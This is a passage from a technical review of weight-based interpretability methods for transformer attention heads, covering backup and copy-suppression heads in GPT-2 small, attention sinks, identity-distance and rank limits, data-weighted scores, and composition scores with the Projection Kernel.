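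They also prove that noisy measurement isn't the only cause of this blind spot. In their toy model, the backup's output has no effect as long as the main component works, so measuring its activation, its gradient or the effect of ablating it can't distinguish it from a useless component. A copying OV matrix is a different kind of evidence, and arguably the better hint for a head like L10H10.

### Why the backups hold back

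The backups seem to do so little in the intact model because of where they attend, which their own OV matrices can't explain. To look for the cause in the weights, McDougall and colleagues passed each of the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary through a name mover's OV matrix and used the result as a query for a later head. They then ranked how well each name matched its own copy. A median rank of 1 means that the name mover's output directs the later head's attention towards the name just copied, and a rank near 141 means that it directs attention away from that name.

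For L9H6 and L9H9, the results were:

- L10H2, L10H10 and L11H2, all backups, had median ranks between 136 and 141.
- L10H6, also a backup, had 114 and 134.
- L10H7 and L11H10, the negative heads, had a median rank of exactly 1 with both name movers.

This suggests that the backups attend less to "Mary" while the name movers are writing it, and that removing the name movers restores that attention, so the backups' copying matrices can copy the name.

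The measure doesn't pick out the backups by itself. L11H9 is a backup but has ranks of only 39 and 106, while L11H6 has a rank of 138 with both name movers and isn't one of the eight. Removing the part of the name movers' output that points towards "Mary" changed little about what most of the backups did, so something else in that output must be controlling them, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what it is.

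Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. An ordinary ablation compares only two states of a component, present and absent, so it can't distinguish a switch from a steady response. They instead vary the task signal in an upstream component by degrees. At λ = 1 the component has its normal value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about the answer, and at λ = −1 it points to the wrong answer. They then measure a later component's contribution E at each setting and fit a straight line:

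```
E(λ) = own + γλ
```

The contribution of a part that switches on would stay flat and then jump. A part with a constant negative γ, called a counterweight, always opposes the upstream signal. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.4, the contribution is only 0.1 in the intact model and rises to 0.5 when the signal is gone. An ablation would make this look like a dormant part switching on, even though nothing in the later component has changed.

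In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. This fits with Gong and colleagues' runs, where the backups already contributed 0.57 before anything was removed. The other three heads are harder to interpret, and straight lines over a limited range don't rule out a switch beyond it.

Ahmad and colleagues also tried to predict γ from the weights in four larger models, mostly for single directions inside MLPs and heads. They measured the alignment between the direction the upstream component writes and the directions the later component reads. Across 81 later components, this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of γ. But it has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a component that compensates for a loss from one that makes the loss worse.

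### Heads that rarely use their OV matrix

Every copying test assumes that the head attends fully to the token in question. This is roughly true of the name movers on IOI sentences, which place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The assumption is much less accurate for many other heads, which attend mostly to the first token, where there is usually little to copy.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured how much attention GPT-2 small gives to the first position, using 300 texts of 40 tokens each, taken from film reviews, math problems and code. They left out the first three layers and the last, where the effect is known to be weaker. In the remaining layers, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 0.563 of their attention on average, leaving less than half for the rest of the text. This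 is an average over heads, so we can't tell from it how many heads are dormant.

GPT-2 attends to the first position largely because of its query bias, a constant vector added to every token's query. The bias adds a term to the attention score that depends only on the position being attended to, and Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this term is unusually large for the first position. When they set the query bias to zero, attention to the first position fell from 0.563 to 0.251. When they gave the first position the positional embedding of the second, it fell to 0.017. Erasing the identity of the first token made almost no difference. A researcher who studied only the product of W_Q and W_K would therefore miss a term that accounts for more than half of the effect.

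Attention to the first token is also an unreliable sign that a head is inactive. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 newer models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each method, they zeroed the heads it picked on each input and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Using the best of their own measures for each model, they could zero about 12% of heads on average and stay within 1% of the original accuracy. When they picked heads by attention to the first token, they could zero less than 5%. In one version of the OLMo 2 model, the two figures were 19.5% and 1.5%.

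The measure that most often worked best was the average size of a head's output compared with the other heads in its layer. This makes sense because a head can attend to several tokens and still write almost nothing if their value vectors are tiny. But measuring output size requires running the model. A score computed only from weights can't account for dormancy, because whether a head is dormant can depend on the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 (layer 16, head 20) that is more dormant on GitHub code than on Wikipedia text.

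### L10H7 and copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that training produces negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit, because they help the model hedge. McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and proposed a more specific explanation, which they call copy suppression.

Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. Head L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On IOI sentences, the same suppression hurts performance because the word that earlier layers have copied is the right answer.

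The OV evidence that L10H7 is an anti-copying head is about as strong as evidence from weights can be. McDougall and colleagues used the effective embedding as input and computed how attending to each token in the vocabulary changes every logit. The attended token was among the ten that L10H7 lowered most for 84.70% of tokens, and in the bottom 5% for 98.86%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

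On real text, when L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. This is close to the 84.70% computed from the weights, so here the matrix predicted what the head writes quite well. The head often suppressed a word closely related to the attended one even more than the attended word itself, such as "prison" when it attended to "prisons".

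But the OV matrix only determines what happens to a token once L10H7 attends to it. At least three different heads could have this matrix:

- One that attends to earlier words regardless of what the model is about to predict, and so discourages repetition in general.
- One that attends to the current word, and so stops the model from saying it twice in a row.
- One that attends to whichever earlier word the model is about to predict.

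Only the third head does copy suppression, and only the QK side can distinguish it from the other two. McDougall and colleagues used effective embeddings as keys and a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a residual stream in which the model is predicting that token. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the token's own. When they used an embedding as the query instead, to represent the current token, the median rank of the token's own key was between 64 and 79, depending on the embedding. L3H0 shows the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 for the current token and about 1,900 for the predicted one.

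The choice of input also matters. With raw embeddings as keys, the median rank of the predicted token for L10H7 drops from 1 to 166. That is still high in a vocabulary of 50,257, but it would not support describing the head as attending specifically to the predicted token.

The QK side also explains why L10H7 looked like several different kinds of head in earlier work. Wang and colleagues described it as a head that suppresses the correct name. Olsson and colleagues had found anti-induction heads, which lower the logit of the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. McDougall and colleagues measured both tendencies in heads from several model families and found them strongly correlated, with L10H7 high on both. In each case, an earlier component predicts a token from the context, and the head suppresses that token.

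L10H7's behavior changes when the prediction is removed, as it should if the head responds to predictions. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name-mover output that the negative heads receive with the name movers' output on a sentence with random names. L10H7 then attended to "Mary" only 0.08 more than to the first "John", and L11H10 attended to the two equally.

This accounts for part of the self-repair described above. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so the logit difference recovers a little. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in IOI to these two heads. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that L10H7's effect on the logit difference turned positive after they removed the name movers.

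### Removing everything except the mechanism

An account of a head can be accurate and still leave out most of what the head does. To find out how much copy suppression covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from L10H7 and measured how much of its effect was left. At each position in the text, they did two things:

1. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with its mean. To find out what the model was predicting, they applied the unembedding to the stream halfway through the run.
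2. From each output they had kept, they retained only the part along the attended token's own unembedding vector, and only if it lowered that token's logit.

They used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same, to compare the model's predictions before and after. As a baseline, they mean-ablated the head's whole direct effect on the logits. Most of L10H7's influence is direct. Removing the direct path raised the loss by about 0.010, compared with 0.0016 for all indirect paths together. The share explained is 1 minus the ratio of the first divergence to the baseline divergence, averaged over OpenWebText.

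The full procedure preserved 76.9% of L10H7's effect. The first restriction alone preserved 95.2%, so very little of the effect comes from tokens that the model isn't predicting. The second restriction alone preserved 81.1%. In the 1% of cases where L10H7 had the largest effect, the full procedure preserved 88.1%.

This test is much more demanding than a copying score, and L10H7 does well on it. But its 76.9% should be compared with the scores of other heads rather than with zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same procedure to the other heads in layers 9 to 11, many kept more than half of their effect, though none did as well as L10H7.

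The figure also depends on the measure. It is 82% if we count how much of the head's average benefit to the loss survives, and 45% if we count the size of the change in loss at each token, whether good or bad. The two differ so much because L10H7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, and the procedure doesn't reproduce the small effects well.

The test is also stricter on the OV side than on the QK side. The OV restriction replaces the head's actual output with the one direction that the weight analysis predicts. The QK restriction only discards some tokens and keeps the head's actual attention to the rest, so it doesn't test whether the QK analysis can predict how much attention each token gets.

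McDougall and colleagues tested the QK side separately by leaving the OV side unchanged and recomputing the attention to each token using only the part of the query along that token's unembedding vector. This preserved 25% of the head's effect. They raised this to 61% by including related words, such as plurals and capitalized forms, and by fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. So the QK matrix correctly indicates which token L10H7 attends to. But how strongly the head attends also depends on something in the query outside the unembedding direction, which the researchers couldn't identify.

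## Distance to the identity and a copying layer that does not look like one

McDougall and colleagues checked what L10H7 writes one vocabulary token at a time. A quicker test leaves the vocabulary out and compares the OV matrix with the identity matrix I, which returns every vector unchanged. If W_OV is close to a positive multiple of I, the head adds a scaled copy of whatever it attends to. If it is close to a negative multiple, the head subtracts one. (An "identity head" is something else, a head that attends to its own position.)

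The simplest distance to the identity is the Frobenius norm of W − I. This penalizes a head that copies perfectly but at double strength, since 2I is exactly as far from I as the zero matrix is. It is usually better to let the scale vary and take the smallest value of ‖W − aI‖ over all numbers a. In d dimensions, the best a is the average diagonal entry, tr(W)/d, and the squared distance is then:

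```
‖W − aI‖² = ‖W‖² (1 − cos²),   where cos = tr(W) / (√d ‖W‖)
```

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between W and I, if we treat each matrix as one long list of numbers. It is 1 for a positive multiple of the identity and −1 for a negative one. The copying score has the same numerator but a different denominator.

### The limit set by rank

The OV matrix W of a GPT-2 small head has rank at most 64, so it maps at least 704 of 768 perpendicular directions to zero. The identity leaves a unit vector in each of those directions unchanged, so the two matrices' outputs differ there by a vector of length 1. The squared Frobenius norm sums the squared errors over a full set of perpendicular directions, so ‖W − I‖² is at least 704 and the distance is at least √704, or about 26.5. A head with all weights set to zero would be √768, or about 27.7, from the identity. However well a head copies, its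 distance from the identity is therefore at least about 96% of the zero head's distance.

The same limit follows from the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) uses to compress language models. According to the theorem, the best rank-r approximation to a matrix keeps its r largest singular components. The identity has 768 singular values of 1, so its best rank-64 approximation keeps 64 of them and leaves out 704.

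A free scale doesn't remove the limit. The trace of a matrix is at most the sum of its singular values, and 64 singular values sum to at most √64 times the Frobenius norm. The cosine with the identity is therefore at most √(64/768), or 0.29. A head reaches this maximum if it copies a 64-dimensional subspace at uniform strength and maps everything orthogonal to it to zero. Its copying score would be 1, because all its non-zero eigenvalues would be positive. A cosine of 0.2 is about 70% of the maximum, though it may look low, and a random head's cosine would typically be only about 0.001 in either direction.

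A low-rank matrix can still look like an identity in a heat map. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, plotted the weight products of pretrained vision transformers and often saw a positive diagonal in the query-key products and a negative one in the value-output products. In language models the pattern was less clear, and the signs were often reversed. They point out that a low-rank random matrix times its own transpose already resembles an identity. For a matrix with the dimensions of a GPT-2 small head, the diagonal entries of this product would be about 1 and the typical off-diagonal entry about 1/8, so the diagonal would stand out. But the 589,056 off-diagonal entries together would put the product about 96 away from the identity, more than three times the identity's own norm.

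In *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, Feng and Li (2026) use a measure that rank doesn't limit. If a head copies within its own subspace, applying its OV matrix T twice should have the same effect as applying it once, up to scale, so T² ≈ αT for some number α. Their score is the squared cosine between T² and T. In six models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters, between 4% and 8% of heads scored at least 0.9. When they paired each head's W_O with the W_V of another head in the same layer, the median score fell to about 0.0001 and no head reached 0.75, so low rank alone doesn't produce high scores.

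The score doesn't identify copying heads, though, as Feng and Li acknowledge. Squaring the cosine discards the sign, and in the three largest models α was negative for 69–76% of the high scorers. A head can also reproduce its input and add something unrelated. Take the rank-1 matrix used earlier to show how to compute eigenvalues quickly:

```
T =  | 3   0 |
     | 4   0 |
```

Here T² = 3T, so Feng and Li's score and the copying score are both 1. But T maps (1, 0) to (3, 4), which is three times the input plus a longer vector perpendicular to it.

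### Layer 0 of the affine-recurrence model

Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, suspected that a whole layer of their model worked like this. They trained a three-layer transformer on sequences of 40-dimensional vectors that follow the rule a_n = c·a_(n−1) + d. The number c and the vector d vary between sequences, so the model has to infer them from the vectors so far. Its inputs are the vectors themselves instead of tokens, and an embedding matrix maps them into a 128-dimensional residual stream. After training, its mean squared error was 0.0001.

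Each layer has eight heads. In layer 0, all but the last attend to the previous vector. Bhargav and Gu plotted the sum of the eight heads' OV matrices, and it didn't look like an identity matrix. Low rank can't be the reason, because each head has rank at most 64, but eight together can easily fill 128 dimensions.

They then applied the matrix to actual residual stream vectors and plotted each of the 128 output coordinates against the matching input coordinate. The points lay close to a straight line through zero, with a slope between 2.1 and 2.5. The R² was 0.832, compared with an average of 0.598 for random vectors. So the layer roughly adds 2.3 times the previous vector to the current one. The summed matrix slightly misrepresents the layer because it treats all eight heads as attending to the same position.

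The R² for random vectors suggests that the matrix is closer to the identity than it looked in the heat map. If the random vectors had no preferred direction, this R² roughly estimates the squared cosine between the matrix and the identity, so the cosine would be about 0.77. In a matrix of this size, the average diagonal entry would then be roughly 14 times as large as a typical off-diagonal one. The diagonal should be easy to see, unless a few very large off-diagonal entries dominate the color scale. The heat map may have been more misleading here than a number would have been.

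The matrix copies real vectors better than random ones because real vectors occupy only some of the 128 dimensions. The stream entering layer 0 contains only an embedded vector and a position vector. The embedded vectors span at most 40 dimensions, and the positions add at most 14 more because the sequences are at most 14 vectors long. The layer's inputs therefore leave at least 74 dimensions unused. What the matrix does in those dimensions has no effect on the model, but it counts fully towards the distance to the identity.

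Bhargav and Gu propose instead that the layer copies within the embedding space, the 40 dimensions that embedded vectors can reach, while writing other information into the remaining 88. As evidence, they report that 84.15% of the information the layer moves lies outside the embedding space. This figure is a ratio of lengths. Squared lengths add up to a whole, but lengths do not, so the share should be computed from squared lengths, which gives about 71%. A vector pointing in a random direction would have 88/128 of its squared length outside the embedding space, or 69%, so 71% is close to what we would expect by chance.

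It also fits poorly with the R² of 0.832. If the inputs lay entirely inside the embedding space, outputs that tracked them this closely could have only about 17% of their squared length outside it. The two figures are compatible only if at least 30% of a typical input vector's squared length is outside the embedding space too. In layer 0, that part must come from the position vectors. The layer probably copies positions along with the embedded vectors, so some of what Bhargav and Gu count as new information may be more copying. They could check by computing the R² with both input and output restricted to the 40 embedding dimensions.

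Other evidence supports the broader claim that layer 0 makes a first guess. The outputs of its heads point towards the correct next vector, and the stream after layer 0 already gives a reasonable estimate of the answer. But the paper doesn't ablate layer 0, so we don't know how much the final prediction depends on this guess.

### Layers 1 and 2

In layer 2, the heads behave the way their matrices look. The OV matrices look like negative identities and the QK matrices like positive ones, which suggests that each head attends to vectors similar to the current one and subtracts them. The heads do have negative copying scores, and their outputs point away from the correct answer. Bhargav and Gu conclude that layer 0 overshoots and layer 2 corrects the overshoot. The rank limit is also much looser in this model, because a head of rank 64 in 128 dimensions can have a cosine of up to 0.71 with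 the identity.

To test the QK side, they replaced the QK matrix in five of the eight heads with a random matrix of the same rank that acts as an identity on half the dimensions and as zero on the rest. The error stayed at 0.0001. They take this as strong evidence that the original QK matrices approximate the identity, but the test lacks a control. If the error also stayed at 0.0001 when the heads attended equally to every position, the result would only show that the model doesn't depend much on where these heads attend. They didn't run a similar test on the OV matrices, which do the subtracting.

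Layer 1 is harder to interpret. Most of its heads attend to the second vector in the sequence, and their direct contribution to the answer is near zero. The OV matrix shown in the paper is sparse and seems to write mainly in one direction. When Bhargav and Gu replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over 1,000 samples, the error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They call this very close to the original and conclude that the outputs don't depend much on the input and that the heads are comparatively less useful.

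But the error doubled. Whether that is a small change depends on the comparison. The largest vector in each sequence has a length between 1 and 2, so its squared coordinates average between 0.025 and 0.1. An error of 0.0002 is tiny next to that, and the model clearly still gets roughly the right answer. But the loss is substantial compared with the precision the model reached in training. Removing the part of layer 1's output that varies with the input would account for as much as half of the remaining error. The errors are given to only one significant digit, so the true ratio between them could be anywhere from almost 1 to 5.

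Two further gaps weaken the conclusion that layer 1 is less useful. Bhargav and Gu suspect that these heads mainly add a constant, and mean ablation leaves that constant in place. They also don't report the same ablation for layers 0 and 2, which would show how large an increase to expect from ablating a layer that matters.

### Weighting the distance by the inputs

The plain distance to the identity treats every input direction as equally important. When engineers compress language models, a small error in the weights can cause a large error in the output if it affects a direction common in the inputs. They therefore weight the error by the inputs, and the same method works for the distance to the identity.

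Write M for W − aI. For a single input x, the squared error of Wx as a copy of ax is ‖Mx‖², which equals tr(M x xᵀ Mᵀ). Averaging over the inputs replaces xxᵀ with its average, the second-moment matrix C:

```
average of ‖Wx − ax‖²  =  tr( (W − aI) C (W − aI)ᵀ )
```

*GlowQ* (An, Suh and Kim, 2026) uses this formula to correct errors from storing weights at low precision. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, C is a multiple of the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the plain Frobenius distance.

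The best scale is now a = tr(WC)/tr(C), and the share of the output's average squared length that a scaled copy of the input accounts for is

```
share = tr(WC)² / ( tr(C) · tr(W C Wᵀ) )
```

This is the squared cosine from before, but it accounts for the inputs. It is close to what Bhargav and Gu estimated when they computed R² on real vectors.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the inputs can matter:

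```
W =  | 2    0 |
     | 0   −2 |
```

Let W = diag(2, −2). Its trace is zero, so its cosine with the identity and its copying score are both zero. Suppose the two input coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 99 and 1, and let C be the inputs' second-moment matrix. Then tr(WC) = 198 − 2 = 196, tr(C) = 100 and tr(WCWᵀ) = 400. The best scale is 1.96, and a scaled copy of the input accounts for 196²/40,000, or 96%, of the output's mean square. On these inputs, W is very nearly a copying matrix. If we swap the two mean squares, the best scale becomes −1.96, and W is very nearly an anti-copying matrix.

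Weighting also loosens the rank limit. A head of rank 64 can copy almost perfectly if its inputs lie almost entirely in 64 dimensions. More generally, the copy misses at least the share of the inputs' squared length that lies outside their 64 most-used directions. In the attention inputs that An and colleagues measured in a language model, variation along the r-th most-used direction fell roughly as 1/r^1.19 over most of the range. If the inputs to a GPT-2 small head followed that law across all 768 dimensions, the unavoidable error would drop from 92% of the squared length to about 20%.

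The remaining choice is whether to subtract the average input first. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026), another compression paper, leaves it in, while An and colleagues center the inputs. The formula above needs the uncentered version, since the average is part of the head's input. But if all inputs share a large common component, a head could score high just by copying that component, which carries no information about which token the head attended to. The centered version is the better test of the claim that a head passes on what distinguishes one token from another.

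A score weighted by the inputs still counts everything a head writes in a new direction as an error. The matrix T above sends (1, 0) to (3, 4), so even if every input lies along (1, 0), a scaled copy accounts for only 9/25 of the output's squared length. If later layers ignore the second coordinate, the other 16/25 doesn't matter and T is in practice a perfect copier. A score would need to weight the outputs as well to reflect this.

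### Comparing heads by what they read and write

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used data weighting to compare heads with one another instead of with the identity. They studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In layer 1, head L1H1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but most of the other five heads also attend to recent tokens to some extent. They wanted to know whether these heads move the same information.

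For each head, they multiplied the OV matrix by the main directions of variation in the centered inputs, each scaled by how much the inputs vary along it. From the weighted matrix W, they formed a read matrix WᵀW, which captures the input directions the head uses, and a write matrix WWᵀ, which captures the directions it writes to. They then computed the cosine between the read matrices of each pair of heads, and between their write matrices. For comparison, they computed the cosine between the raw OV matrices.

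These cosines need a baseline, because read and write matrices overlap even when the heads are random. Without data weighting, two random heads of this size have an expected cosine of 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or about 0.14. There is no such formula for the weighted case, so Bushnaq and colleagues simulated random heads and weighted them by the same data.

Bushnaq and colleagues left out L1H4, which showed little of the previous-token behavior. Among the other heads, the read matrices were about as similar to each other as random matrices or slightly less so, and the write matrices were about as similar or slightly more so. They describe these effects as very weak. The raw OV matrices also looked unrelated, except that those of L1H1 and L1H2 were more similar than chance. The weighted comparison, however, indicated that these two heads write to quite different subspaces.

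The resemblance between L1H1 and L1H2 might lie in input directions that real text rarely uses, which the weighting would discount. But the weighted comparison also differs from the raw one because it uses read and write matrices, which drop the pairing between input and output directions. Two heads could read the same directions and write to the same directions while connecting them differently. Read and write matrices also drop the sign, so they are identical for W and −W, and a copying head could look the same as an anti-copying head. To isolate the effect of weighting, we would need the cosine between the weighted OV matrices, which keeps both the pairing and the sign.

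Weighting lets us focus the comparison on one behavior by choosing the data. Bushnaq and colleagues had split the layer's weight matrices into many rank-1 pieces, and one piece of the key matrix mattered on about 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. When they weighted by those tokens alone, the heads still read from fairly different subspaces but wrote to somewhat more similar ones than random heads would. The raw cosine can't isolate a behavior this way, because it uses only the weights, which are the same on every token.

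Bushnaq and colleagues also have causal evidence about where the heads attend. Ablating a single piece of the query matrix sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. They ran no comparable test on the OV side, so their suggestion that the heads carry different information from the previous token rests on the matrix comparisons.

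## Composition scores from a two-layer model to GPT-2 small

Bushnaq and colleagues compared heads in the same layer, which run in parallel and so can't pass information to each other. Elhage and colleagues devised the composition score to measure connections between heads in different layers, using only the weights.

### Queries, keys and values

An earlier head can influence a later one in three ways:

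- Q-composition: the earlier head's output at the current position changes the later head's query, and with it where the later head attends. The S-inhibition heads act on the name movers in this way.
- K-composition: the earlier head's output at some other position changes the key there, which makes the later head attend to that position more or less. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads in this way.
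- V-composition: the later head passes on something the earlier head wrote. The pair then works like a single "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. Two heads that each attend to the previous token would together move information from two tokens back.

For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the scores are:

```
Q:  ‖W_QK(2)ᵀ W_OV(1)‖ / ( ‖W_QK(2)‖ · ‖W_OV(1)‖ )
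K:  ‖W_QK(2)  W_OV(1)‖ / ( ‖W_QK(2)‖ · ‖W_OV(1)‖ )
V:  ‖W_OV(2)  W_OV(1)‖ / ( ‖W_OV(2)‖ · ‖W_OV(1)‖ )
```

All norms are Frobenius norms. The numerator is large if head 2 reads the directions that head 1 writes, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of the two matrices. The Q and K scores differ by a transpose because the attention score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j has the query's position on the left and the key's on the right.

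Like other scores built on norms, composition scores have no sign, so a head that increased the name movers' attention to "John" could have exactly the same Q-composition score as an S-inhibition head, which reduces it.

### What counts as a high score

The scores run from 0 to 1, but two heads can reach 1 only if both matrices have rank 1. For heads like those of GPT-2 small, the realistic range is much narrower. Suppose both matrices have rank 64 and a flat spectrum, meaning that all their non-zero singular values are equal. We can then treat them as projections onto 64-dimensional subspaces of the stream, each with a norm of √64:

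```
identical subspaces:  √64 / (√64 · √64)         = 1/√64   = 0.125
random subspaces:     √(64²/768) / (√64 · √64)  = 1/√768  ≈ 0.036
```

We would expect a composition score of 0.036 by chance, and 0.125 is a perfect match. The score for a perfect match depends on the singular values, unlike the chance value, and can go well above 0.125 if a few of them dominate. A score of 0.1 could therefore mean that two heads share most of their directions, or that they share a single strong one.

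A score far above chance can also reflect only a small excess overlap. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximate distribution for the overlap of random subspaces, which implies that a random pair's score has a standard deviation of only about 1% of its average. A pair with flat spectra and a score of 0.040 would be about 11 standard deviations above chance, but its overlap would exceed a random pair's by the equivalent of only 1.2 dimensions out of 64.

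### The 2021 diagram and its correction

Elhage and colleagues plotted the three scores for all pairs of heads in their two-layer model, after subtracting the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Only K-composition stood out, and only between the second-layer induction heads and one first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token. They concluded that most heads weren't involved in substantial composition and worked much like the heads of a one-layer model.

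Although the V-composition scores were low, virtual heads could still matter together, because every pair of heads in different layers forms one and there are many such pairs. The ablation described earlier was run to test this. It found that these second-order paths, which pass through two OV matrices in a row, contributed little, consistent with the low scores.

These were the scores that Elhage and colleagues later had to correct, because their software had swapped the order of products, which preserves the non-zero eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. Two small matrices are enough to show how badly this can distort a composition score:

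```
A =  | 0   1 |        B =  | 1   0 |
     | 0   0 |             | 0   0 |

AB = | 0   0 |        BA = | 0   1 |
     | 0   0 |             | 0   0 |
```

AB and BA both have only zero eigenvalues, but AB has norm 0 and BA has norm 1. Suppose A belongs to the earlier head and B to the later one. A writes only to the first coordinate, the only one B reads. The correct product is BA, and the composition score is 1, the highest possible. Software that swapped the two matrices would report 0.

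For K-composition, the software should have computed the norm of W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. Instead, it moved factors from one end of the product to the other and computed the norm of W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ or of W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O. Both orderings put W_V next to W_Qᵀ, so a pair of heads could score high only if the later head's queries read the same directions of the residual stream as the earlier head's values.

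An induction head and its previous-token head meet this extra condition because both read token identity. The induction head compares the current token with earlier ones, and the previous-token head passes on which token came before. The faulty formula therefore detected induction well but filtered out other kinds of composition.

In the corrected diagram, the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads is as important as before, but the diagram also shows more composition between heads. Most notably, two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

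The ablation couldn't have revealed this, because it holds attention patterns fixed, while Q- and K-composition work by changing them. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this limit and noted that variants of the method could isolate Q- and K-composition. The ablation is still useful because it doesn't rely on the faulty scores and supports the claim that V-composition matters little in this model. But readers could easily have mistaken its agreement with one part of the diagram for support for the whole.

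Even the correct formula can miss a connection in a two-layer model. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied it to a two-layer attention-only model from TransformerLens with eight heads per layer. Only one of the two strongest previous-token heads had a high K-composition score with the strongest induction head. Many unrelated pairs of heads also had sizeable scores.

Some evidence from training supports composition scores. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks K-composition while a two-layer model learns. In later stages of training, the heads that become induction heads lose K-composition with first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads. This fits the usual account of how induction heads form, but the evidence again comes only from comparing weights.

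### Known connections in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a better test because path patching had already established which heads in the IOI circuit feed into which others. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (*Talking Heads*, 2024) tried to recover these connections from composition scores. They expected, for example, a high V-composition score from the duplicate-token head L3H0 to the S-inhibition head L7H9, and a high Q-composition score from L7H9 to the name mover L9H9. They found the scores "largely noisy and uninterpretable", and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head.

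They demonstrate this only briefly, so it is hard to tell how badly the score performs. Their remedy is to score individual singular components instead of whole matrices, and it works for some of the connections.

Merullo and colleagues add that the score was already known to be very noisy in larger models, citing *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024). The citation is surprising because that paper studies two-layer attention-only models and uses attention patterns and ablations to determine how the heads are connected. But it does give a reason to expect problems with any score for pairs of heads.

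Singh and colleagues trained their model on sequences that show two images with arbitrary labels, then a third image from one of the same two classes, which the model has to label. Several of the eight second-layer heads became strong induction heads, and three first-layer heads became previous-token heads. Ablations showed that any one of the three previous-token heads was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to achieve above-chance accuracy. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were many-to-many, and the previous-token heads were largely redundant.

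Redundancy also hid the importance of the induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. When Singh and colleagues instead switched off all second-layer heads except one, the strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and heads that attended more strongly to the correct label were more accurate. With this kind of redundancy, a real connection may have an unremarkable composition score, and ablating one head may not reveal the connection either. Singh and colleagues also observed non-negligible V-composition, so its absence from the 2021 model isn't a general feature of two-layer transformers.

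Depth adds another problem because the product of two heads' matrices covers only the direct route between them, and L3H0 and L7H9 have several MLPs in between. When Wang and colleagues patched paths between heads, they let the MLPs respond to the change, so some of the effect they measured may have passed through MLPs.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) uses a score that tries to account for the layers in between. It first multiplies the earlier head's OV matrix by a matrix A that represents the transformations on the way to the later head. It also reduces the later head's QK matrix to a single component, whose key side reads one direction u:

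```
score = ‖uᵀ A W_OV‖ / ‖A W_OV‖
```

The square of this score is the share of the transported output's squared Frobenius norm that lies along u. Across four models, the broad regions of layers with high scores also show larger effects in activation patching. This agreement is encouraging, but it is a much weaker result than agreement about which heads are connected.

### The Projection Kernel

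Yamagiwa and colleagues blame the composition score itself, mainly because strong directions dominate it. The squared score is a sum of 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms, one for each pairing of an output direction of the earlier head with an input direction of the later one. Each term is the squared cosine between the two directions, multiplied by both squared singular values and divided by the squared norms. In the highest-scoring pairs of GPT-2 small, between 10 and 100 of these terms typically made up most of the total.

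A single strong direction can dominate a composition score. Suppose two heads each have one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1, which gives each a squared norm of 163. If they share only their strongest direction, their score is 100/163, or 0.61. If they share the other 63 directions but not the strongest, the score is √63/163, or 0.05.

They propose to count directions instead. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The Projection Kernel (PK) adds up the squared cosines:

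```
PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + ... + cos²θ₆₄
```

PK is 64 for identical subspaces and about 5.3 for random ones. The two pairs in the example would score 1 and 63. For Q-composition, PK compares the subspace that the earlier head's W_O writes to with the subspace that the later head's W_Q reads from. It does not use W_V or W_K.

*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), which studies how induction heads form, uses only the largest cosine. This wouldn't work well for whole heads in GPT-2 small, because the largest cosine between two random 64-dimensional subspaces of the stream is already about 0.55.

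PK's way of counting isn't obviously better in principle. If a head stretches one direction ten times as much as the others, most of what it writes may well lie along that direction, and PK doesn't account for this. The composition score does, but like the plain distance to the identity, it assumes that inputs vary equally in all directions. Weighting the earlier head's matrix by its real inputs would remove that assumption, but the score would then no longer depend only on the weights.

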